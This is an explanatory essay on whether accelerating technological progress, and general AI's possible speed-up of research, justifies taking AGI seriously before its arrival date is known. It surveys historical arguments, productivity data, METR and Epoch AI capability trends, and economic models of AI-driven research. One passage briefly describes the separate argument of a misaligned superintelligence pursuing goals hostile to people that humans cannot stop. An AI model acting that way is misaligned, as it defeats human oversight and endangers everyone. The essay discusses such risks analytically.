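# The dangers of accelerating technological progress as a reason to take general AI seriously

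## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Informed people disagree widely about when it will arrive. According to the argument from the pace of change, we should take it seriously now rather than wait until the date is clearer. Technology is already changing fast, general AI could make it change much faster, and fast change leaves little time to correct mistakes. If so, underestimating general AI is risky even for someone with no firm opinion about when it will arrive.

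The argument is about as old as AI research. People have come to it from nuclear weapons, from statistics, from science fiction and from running an AI company, and they rarely set it out step by step. In full it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology is changing fast, and general AI would speed it up.
2. The faster change outruns institutions, the fewer mistakes people can correct.
3. People may be underestimating general AI, and nobody can rule out its early arrival.
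4. Some preparation takes longer than the warning will last.

Conclusion: general AI deserves serious attention before anyone knows its date.

The conclusion is that general AI deserves attention, which people can accept without believing that it will arrive soon. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance of arriving within ten years can accept premise 3 as it stands. The argument depends mostly on the claims about correction and preparation. If people could build every useful safeguard in six months, and clear signs of general AI appeared a year ahead, waiting would be sensible however dangerous the technology was. But a coastal town that needs ten years to raise its sea wall can't wait for a flood warning that comes five years ahead, even if the warning is reliable.

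*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about AI that accelerates research, describes two possible safeguards that are feasible only if work on them starts before the acceleration does. One is an agreement to share power after general AI arrives, and the other is the improvement of slow-moving institutions. Power-sharing probably has to be agreed early because rivals may accept it while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner would have little reason to sign afterwards.

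### Two uses of pace

Premise 1 combines an observation about the present pace of technology with a prediction about general AI, but strictly the argument needs only the prediction. If technology were progressing slowly today and general AI would still make it progress quickly, the other premises would apply unchanged. Writers dwell on the present pace because they also use AI's rapid improvement as evidence that general AI may come soon. This is separate from the idea that very rapid change in an unprepared world does more damage and leaves less time to repair it.

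Both uses appear in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that very capable AI may be near because it has improved so quickly. Three years earlier, he writes, AI struggled with elementary-school arithmetic, and now some of the strongest engineers he knows hand over almost all their coding to it. AI also writes much of Anthropic's own code, and so helps to build its successors. He concludes that if the trend holds, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He also argues that speed matters for jobs, because workers and labour markets react slowly, so a quick change hurts more than a slow one that ends in the same place. He thinks speed alone shows that the transition will be unusually painful, but not that employment will fail to recover.

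Either use can hold without the other. If AI research stalled for twenty years, the evidence for an early date would no longer hold, but speed would still multiply the harm, because a world unprepared for general AI in 2050 would have as little time to react as one unprepared in 2030. If general AI arrived next year but firms took decades to adopt it, the people who predicted an early date would have been right, but the harm from speed might still be slight. So a steep graph of AI progress is direct evidence about dates, but applying it to how much time people would have to correct mistakes requires a further argument that quick improvement in AI means quick change in everything else.

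### Arrival and transition

Authors define general AI differently, and the philosopher Toby Ord remarks in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that this makes their predicted dates hard to compare. Amodei sets a high bar. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. General AI in the sense used above could be much less capable.

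Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. It need not be general, since a system that was excellent at chemistry and engineering but useless at everything else might be transformative. A general AI would also hardly be transformative if it cost more to run than the people whose abilities it matched.

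A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which general or transformative AI arrives, so a single year summarises it badly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI and said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. In work published by the research organisation Forethought, he argues for holding a broad distribution on the grounds that experts who have seen the same evidence still disagree.

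Transition length is how long the change takes once it starts. A distant transition can still be abrupt, though people easily assume it will be gradual. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that the software for machine intelligence would probably take many false starts, and that if so, the machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. Suppose, for illustration, that the software comes thirty years late and that computers double in power every two years in the meantime. After fifteen doublings, the successor to a computer that could just have run one copy of the program could run 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000. The delay would therefore make the change more abrupt once it began.

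Powerful AI can likewise arrive early but take longer to change society. In January 2026, Amodei thought it might be only one or two years away, but he expected many of its effects on society to take a few years longer, so he allowed up to five years for it to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

### From von Neumann to Amodei

The clearest early case for premise 2, about the correction of mistakes, is *Can We Survive Technology?*, which does not involve thinking machines. The mathematician John von Neumann published it in the magazine *Fortune* in June 1955, while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that human reaction times and habits set most time scales, so faster transport and communication did little to shorten the business of trade or politics and instead spread it over a larger area. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, that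 expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the 1950s, the world was "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology, and expansion could no longer absorb further acceleration. He feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could prove decisive before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure.

Von Neumann rejected prohibition because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and because an authority able to enforce a worldwide ban would have to be so perfect that its existence would mean the international problem was already solved. He recommended a long series of small, correct decisions instead. He also gave a reason to doubt that anyone can prepare far ahead. Technological change transforms politics in unpredictable ways, and most contemporary "first guesses" about the results are wrong. His own essay predicted that energy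 might be free within a few decades and that deliberate control of the climate would probably come in about the same time, and neither has happened. The difficulty of prediction is a problem for premise 4, which is of little use unless it helps to start preparing before the details are known.

The idea that machines could speed up progress has a separate origin. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and the result would be what Good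 called an "intelligence explosion". The second half of premise 1, that general AI would be an invention that produces further inventions, comes from this idea. Good drew a very different conclusion, however, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

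Vinge combined von Neumann's idea of accelerating progress with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought acceleration alone would produce more technology than society could ever properly absorb, but that superhuman intelligence would push progress beyond any hope of control. He argued by analogy that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine outcomes, and that a mind able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His more useful addition to the argument from pace was the claim that the event that sets off the change will probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He thought competition made the change impossible to prevent, though people could still influence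 the conditions in which it began.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, put more stress on the danger of acting too late. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had been alarmed by a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that technological progress accelerates in a lawlike way. Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the products of these fields might copy themselves, and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. He complained that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". His comparison with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, supports premise 4. Joy thought the conferences began about fifteen years too late, which would put the right moment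 at 1942, when the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb was getting under way. Von Neumann had trusted day-to-day judgment, but Joy wanted more thinking in advance and wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether.

Joy met two objections that still come up. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which assumes a long transition. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared his warning with the predictions of the 1950s, when enthusiasts foresaw a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. Their comparison is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts, including Joy's. It is a weaker objection to his point about Pugwash, because someone can be quite unsure whether a danger will materialise and still notice that the defence takes fifteen years to organise.

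Amodei's essay adds testimony from inside a leading AI company that the loop Good imagined has begun in a modest form. It also separates the dangers more clearly. Amodei asks the reader to imagine fifty million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as anyone else. He then lists five worries about this "country of geniuses in a datacenter". For the fifth, which he calls indirect effects, he assumes that the other four have been dealt with and that the geniuses have begun to deliver a century of progress in a decade. He thinks something could still go badly wrong, because the problems that come with such rapid progress may also arrive fast.

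### How pace differs from bad goals

People who worry about AI in public use the argument from pace often, though they do not always separate it from its neighbours. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, had several language models extract the chains of premises behind guests' opinions about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme. They first posted the study in December 2025. Their revision of September 2026 covers 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and a further 120 about jobs. These are some of the lines of reasoning they found:

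| Line of reasoning | Topic and attitude | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Existential risk, pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Runaway technology outpaces human control | Existential risk, pessimistic | 11 | 10 |
| Rapid AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | Existential risk, pessimistic | 9 | 9 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | Existential risk, optimistic | 10 | 10 |
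| Disruption outpaces institutional adaptation | Jobs, pessimistic | 5 | 5 |

The chains about runaway technology resemble von Neumann's and Joy's arguments, since they cover biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. The chains about rapid AI progress are the modern version of the argument. All the numbers are small, the speakers are guests on one programme, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether anybody's reasoning is sound. The more telling finding is that, when the researchers traced disagreements about existential risk to their roots, about 40 per cent concerned causes and 26 per cent forecasts, against 11 per cent for values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, a question that evidence can inform.

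The table's top row, about misaligned superintelligence, is a different argument, in which a very capable AI pursues goals that leave no place for people, and people cannot stop it. In the argument from pace, the AI may do exactly what its users ask. An obedient AI might, within three years, give a country's laboratories cheap ways to redesign microbes and alter human intelligence, while the country's regulators take ten years to assess a new class of drug. That country may be in serious trouble even though nobody there has built an AI with bad goals. One of Amodei's examples is of this kind: an effort to make people more intelligent that also makes them more unstable or power-hungry.

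A society could solve the problem of AI's goals without solving the problem of pace, or the reverse. The two aggravate each other, since engineers with months to test a system are more likely to miss a bad goal than engineers with years. Success with goals might also ease the problem of pace, if trustworthy AI could speed up courts and regulators as much as laboratories. Amodei hopes that AI will help people anticipate and prevent such problems. But according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, some of the challenges will come before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them.

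## Is technological progress speeding up?

People who say that technology is accelerating usually mean that more seems to change each year than the year before. That can happen under steady exponential growth, where the growth rate stays the same. Suppose that a country's technology stands at 100 on some scale and improves by 2 per cent a year. It will reach about 200 after 35 years and about 400 after 70. The second doubling adds twice as much as the first in the same amount of time, and anyone who lives through both will notice the difference.

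Now suppose that in a neighbouring country the growth rate doubles whenever technology does, from 2 per cent to 4 and then to 8. The first doubling takes 35 years, the second takes half as long and the third takes under nine years. Technology there reaches 400 after about 52 years and 1,600 after about 66, before the first country reaches 400. In theory it passes every finite level before year 70, though in practice something would run out first. Institutions that can handle a doubling every 35 years may cope indefinitely in the first country, but in the second they have less time for each doubling than for the last, and eventually too little.

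### Technology before AI

Ray Kurzweil thinks the whole world resembles the second country. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so the growth rate rises as technology improves. He thought the rate of progress doubled every ten years. On that assumption, progress would be 1,024 times as fast in 2100 as in 2000, and the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, with the first hundred years' worth arriving by about 2025.

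His best evidence was the price of computing. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Those figures show a rising growth rate, but only for one technology, and the doubling time later lengthened. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that computing speed per dollar for graphics chips, which run most AI, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

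For technology in general, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with each event's age on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. Points from fifteen different lists fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, and he took this to show that the gaps keep shrinking. But people remember the recent past in more detail. A historian who picks one milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten will get gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and a nearly straight line, whatever happened in between. Using fifteen lists does little to correct this bias if they all share it. The writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), objected that someone drawing such a chart in an earlier period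 would have seen the gaps shrink towards their own time.

Economists who have tried to measure progress more directly find nothing like Kurzweil's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many researchers American research spending could hire by dividing that spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. It compares this number with the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen about twentyfold, while productivity growth has stayed roughly constant or drifted down. Each researcher's contribution to growth has therefore halved about every 13 years. The paper finds similar declines in research on crop yields, medicine and computer chips. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, has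 depended on a growing research effort. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Part of this result comes from measuring progress in percentages. Two per cent of a large economy is more than two per cent of a small one, so researchers look more productive when gains are measured in absolute terms. But this doesn't show that progress is accelerating. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that a straight line fits American productivity since the Second World War better than an exponential curve does, and when productivity grows in a straight line, its percentage growth rate falls every year.

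The standard statistics show a similar pattern. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016) estimated that total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 0.6 per cent between 1970 and 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0 per cent in the decade when the internet spread, then fell to 0.4 per cent in the following decade. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) calculated that the slowdown after 2004 was costing the country nearly $3 trillion of output a year by 2015. Official figures may miss the value of free online services, but most estimates of that value are much smaller than the lost output. If a century's worth of progress did arrive between 2000 and 2025, it is barely visible in the productivity figures.

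The much-quoted finding that science is becoming less disruptive is less secure. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later authors cite them. A work scores high if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, as happened with the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, and low if they cite both. The average score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) replied that a paper with no recorded references receives the highest possible score, and that old records often lack references because nobody entered them. Correcting for this removes most of the decline in that analysis. Park and his colleagues answer that the decline survives such corrections,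 and the dispute continues. Even the original study found that the number of highly disruptive works held roughly steady while the total grew enormously, which is consistent with an ever larger research effort producing important ideas at a constant rate.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further and suggests that growth has already peaked. In *Some Reasons Not to Expect a Growth Explosion* (2021), he observes that the world economy grew fastest in the 1960s and has slowed since, even though there are now far more scientists and computers. Growth averaged a little over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent in the 2010s. He also argues that many technologies are too close to physical limits on efficiency to improve by further orders of magnitude. For example, an engine that turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into useful work can never become three times as efficient.

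Some of the fall that Vinding describes comes from slower growth in the world's population, which was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1 per cent. The world economy grew by well under 1 per cent a year before the industrial revolution, so growth has sped up over the past thousand years even though it has slowed since 1965. Vinding's evidence is strong against the idea that technology is speeding up by itself, but weaker against the idea that general AI would speed it up, because machines could not do most of the work of research at any point since 1965.

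### Time horizons

The evidence about AI is different. The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually completes ten-minute tasks and rarely completes week-long ones. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

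METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the best horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, when it reached about an hour. Its latest results, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the best horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been only about seven hours by then.

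AI progress has sped up, but it is less clear that it is still speeding up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision that enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than 89 days, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so the difference doesn't show a slowdown. Together, the figures suggest that AI moved from a slower trend to a faster one around 2024, but they don't show the doubling time shrinking further since then.

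METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In reality, some people fail, some tasks have only a few human attempts, and for others METR has to estimate the time. In its January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The speed of improvement is therefore more certain than the level, unless the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones. In that case the doubling time could be wrong too, and the public data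 aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. By METR's January estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so much of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty hardly rises. The later growth from one hour to 27 hours was outside that range and at least as fast. Fithian's result means that a doubling of the horizon is not a fixed amount of improvement, but it does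 not indicate a coming slowdown.

### An index and two benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI has another measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

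Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. This looks like the same change of pace METR found. It counts as acceleration only if a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130, which is hard to check on this kind of index.

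The pace may have increased again since. Between September 2024 and early October 2025, the best score rose by about 14 points, from 137 to 150. In the next thirteen months it rose by about 24, to the 174 that Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is near the top of the range of 164 to 174 that Epoch's trend line allowed for mid-November. One model's score is weak evidence, particularly as Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds tests. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an investigation inside the company, also found faster progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.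 METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

AI models' scores on some benchmarks have risen quickly. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 per cent in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent in the standard test conditions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent in conditions adapted to OpenAI's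 models.

Jumps like these are poor evidence of acceleration. Designers choose problems that current models fail, so first scores are nearly always close to zero. Once models start to solve some of the problems, they often solve most of the rest soon after. Steady improvement would produce much the same curve. Benchmarks also tend to cover what AI does best. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined, and those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easy to improve models there by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model when its output succeeds. Epoch warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

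### From 27 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the starting point of 27 hours, or log<sub>2</sub>(6.2) ≈ 2.6 doublings away. If each doubling continued to take 3.6 months, then in about nine months, in the late summer of 2027, models would complete month-long tasks half the time. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until the spring of 2028. If the 27 hours were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date at the new rate would be only about four months later.

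Even if the trend continues, it is not a forecast of general AI. A month-long horizon would mean that AI succeeds half the time at month-long software tasks whose results a computer can check. General AI would have to do far more, and much of the work people do in a month can't be checked against a known correct answer.

Epoch AI has tested this difference on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models averaged 65 per cent in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored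 82, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's own index. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and rated their own output above better work by people. But if the grading was comparable in both rounds, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so models still seem to be improving at real work.

The gap may be wider inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons projected from Epoch's index with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam calculated that the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are 33 times longer in the projections than in OpenAI's work, and 41 times longer than in Google's. He also found that the gap was growing. His comparison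 is rough, because the long horizons are projections rather than METR's measurements, and people at work sometimes give a model a job that nobody could complete as described. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the new rate. An error of that size matters to anyone predicting when AI will do a month of ordinary research, and they couldn't detect it by extrapolating from METR's data.

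METR has also tried to measure judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were clearly below it. But these grades don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

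Even among checkable tasks, METR had few left by January that the newest models could not do, and longer ones are expensive to make. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of their work, and the models may have improved by the time the specialists finish. METR's measurements could therefore become less precise just as general AI gets close, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for clear evidence.

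The case for acceleration is strong for AI, at least on work that a computer can check, and weak for technology in general before AI. The argument from pace doesn't need Kurzweil's law. Its evidence for an early date is that AI is progressing rapidly. That progress need not keep accelerating, since a constant doubling time of 3.6 months already multiplies the time horizon by ten every year. The findings of Bloom and his colleagues are more informative than Kurzweil's about whether AI would speed up everything else. People kept progress roughly steady for ninety years by increasing research effort about twentyfold, and they can't keep hiring at that rate forever. An AI that could do research might increase that effort much faster than universities and companies can by training people.

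## Could general AI speed up the rest of technology?

More research effort speeds up technological progress, though far from proportionally. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that once general AI does as much research as all human researchers together, a point they call parity, the following decade will more likely than not bring at least as much technological progress as a century would at the recent rate.

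Their argument starts from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while they estimated in early 2025 that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. AI's growth hardly affects the total while AI contributes very little, but affects it a great deal once it contributes as much as people do. If people and AI each contribute one unit of effort in one year, people will contribute 1.04 units the next year and AI 25.

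### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse turn effort into progress with the research production function, a standard equation in the economics of growth:

(dA/dt) / A = α S<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>−β</sup>

The left side is the growth rate of technology, A. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes", which happens when people doing research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent β represents "fishing out", which means that people make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. If β is 2.4, each time technology doubles, the same researchers produce only about a fifth as much growth.

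Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the right side of the equation stays constant, so S<sup>λ</sup> must grow as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. S<sup>λ</sup> grows λ times as fast as S, and A<sup>β</sup> grows β times as fast as A, so the steady growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 0.75, β is 2.4 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year.

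Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that pace, or 12.5 per cent a year. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, effort must first jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. New ideas also become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end, the world needs roughly 600 times as much research effort as it had at the start.

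In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year after parity, or about ten million times in a decade. According to their equation, technology would become about 50 times as advanced over that decade, a very poor return on the added effort but still as much progress as more than 300 years would bring at the old rate. The equation may not hold for such a large increase, though, because the values of λ and β come from Bloom and his colleagues' study of the American economy, where research effort rose only about twentyfold.

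### Where the ten million comes from

The scenario multiplies three trends: the computing power used to train a model, the efficiency of the software, and the computing power available to run copies of the model. Better training counts towards research effort because it lets developers run a model of a given ability with less computing power, and so run more copies on the same chips. The calculation leaves out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as better tools, which Anthropic informally estimated were worth another threefold gain each year. It also leaves out the possibility that the AI systems doing research will become smarter as well as more numerous.

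These trends date from early 2025. The last column below gives more recent estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Conservative scenario | More recent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4.5× | no growth | little data since 2024 |
| Efficiency of AI software | 3× | 2.5× | 1.5× to 10× |
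| Computing power for running AI | 2.5× | 2× | 3.3× (all AI chips) |
| Combined research effort | at least 25× | 5× | |

The supply of chips has grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. Efficiency is harder to judge. They thought the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, because one price had dropped from $20 to about four cents in under three years. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore starts from an estimate that removes the effect of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of models with freely available weights to estimate that the computation needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Tadepalli combines this with three other estimates and settles on about 2.5. Multiplying 2.5 by 3.3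 gives growth in research effort of about eightfold a year, which is a third of the 2025 figure but more than the conservative scenario needs.

Another weakness of that scenario is its assumption that a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing, yet the computing power for running AI still multiplies a thousandfold in ten years. This may be possible, since developers can spread those chips over many sites and chips become more efficient, but it would be hard with electricity in short supply. Local opposition is already an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If computing power didn't grow at all, efficiency gains of 2.5 times a year would increase research effort only about 10,000-fold over ten years. That would still be well above 600,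 if research consisted only of thinking.

### Experiments and equipment

Much research is physical work. Chemists need laboratories, and a drug trial can't finish before the drug has had time to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 70 per cent in research effort, roughly labour's share of American research spending, and physical work the other 30. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking must be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and thinking must then grow by 57 per cent a year instead of 40. Over the decade, thinking would have to reach about 7,400 times its original level, and they allow for 10,000. The ten million available is far more than that, though efficiency gains alone would leave nothing to spare.

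This blend favours AI because it assumes enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable model, credited to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, researchers first do the work they can do in parallel, and eventually an extra researcher can only wait for other people's experiments to finish. The growth rate rises with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase adds 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying effort by ten million raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year.

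That is thirteen times the old rate, but technology reaches it only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a constant rate until then, technology grows by an average of about 10.6 per cent a year, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress. The model also ignores fishing out, the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a full century is no longer clear here, especially once they include fishing out. Institutions would probably find 70 years of change in a decade nearly as hard to handle as 100, so the argument from pace doesn't depend on getting a full century.

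Delays slow research most when experiments depend on each other. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers might plan a thousand five-year trials and run them all at once. But if the design of each trial depends on the result of the last, four trials take twenty years, however much thinking goes into them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a single delay would only postpone the century of progress by a few years. But a chain of delays could make that progress impossible in the field affected.

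They reply that the overall pace is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth even with none in medicine or particle physics. This defends the figure but changes what it means, since most people who imagine a century of progress expect it to include new medicines.

They also argue that AI could get much more out of each experiment. It could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the next experiment. For example, they estimate that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken about 80 years with laboratory methods. But a protein's shape doesn't fully determine what a drug aimed at it will do in a patient, so drugs still have to be tested in patients,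 which is the slow part of drug development.

Robots might make equipment less scarce by building it. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories take two years to reproduce themselves, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, so the number of factories grows about 16-fold in a decade. But research effort in the conservative scenario grows by a factor of ten million, so laboratories would still become much scarcer relative to the researchers who wanted to use them.

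### When AI improves AI

In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the better AI then improves it further, without extra hardware. The conservative scenario doesn't need this loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate progress. In their aggressive scenario it does, and research effort grows a hundred trillion-fold in the decade after parity.

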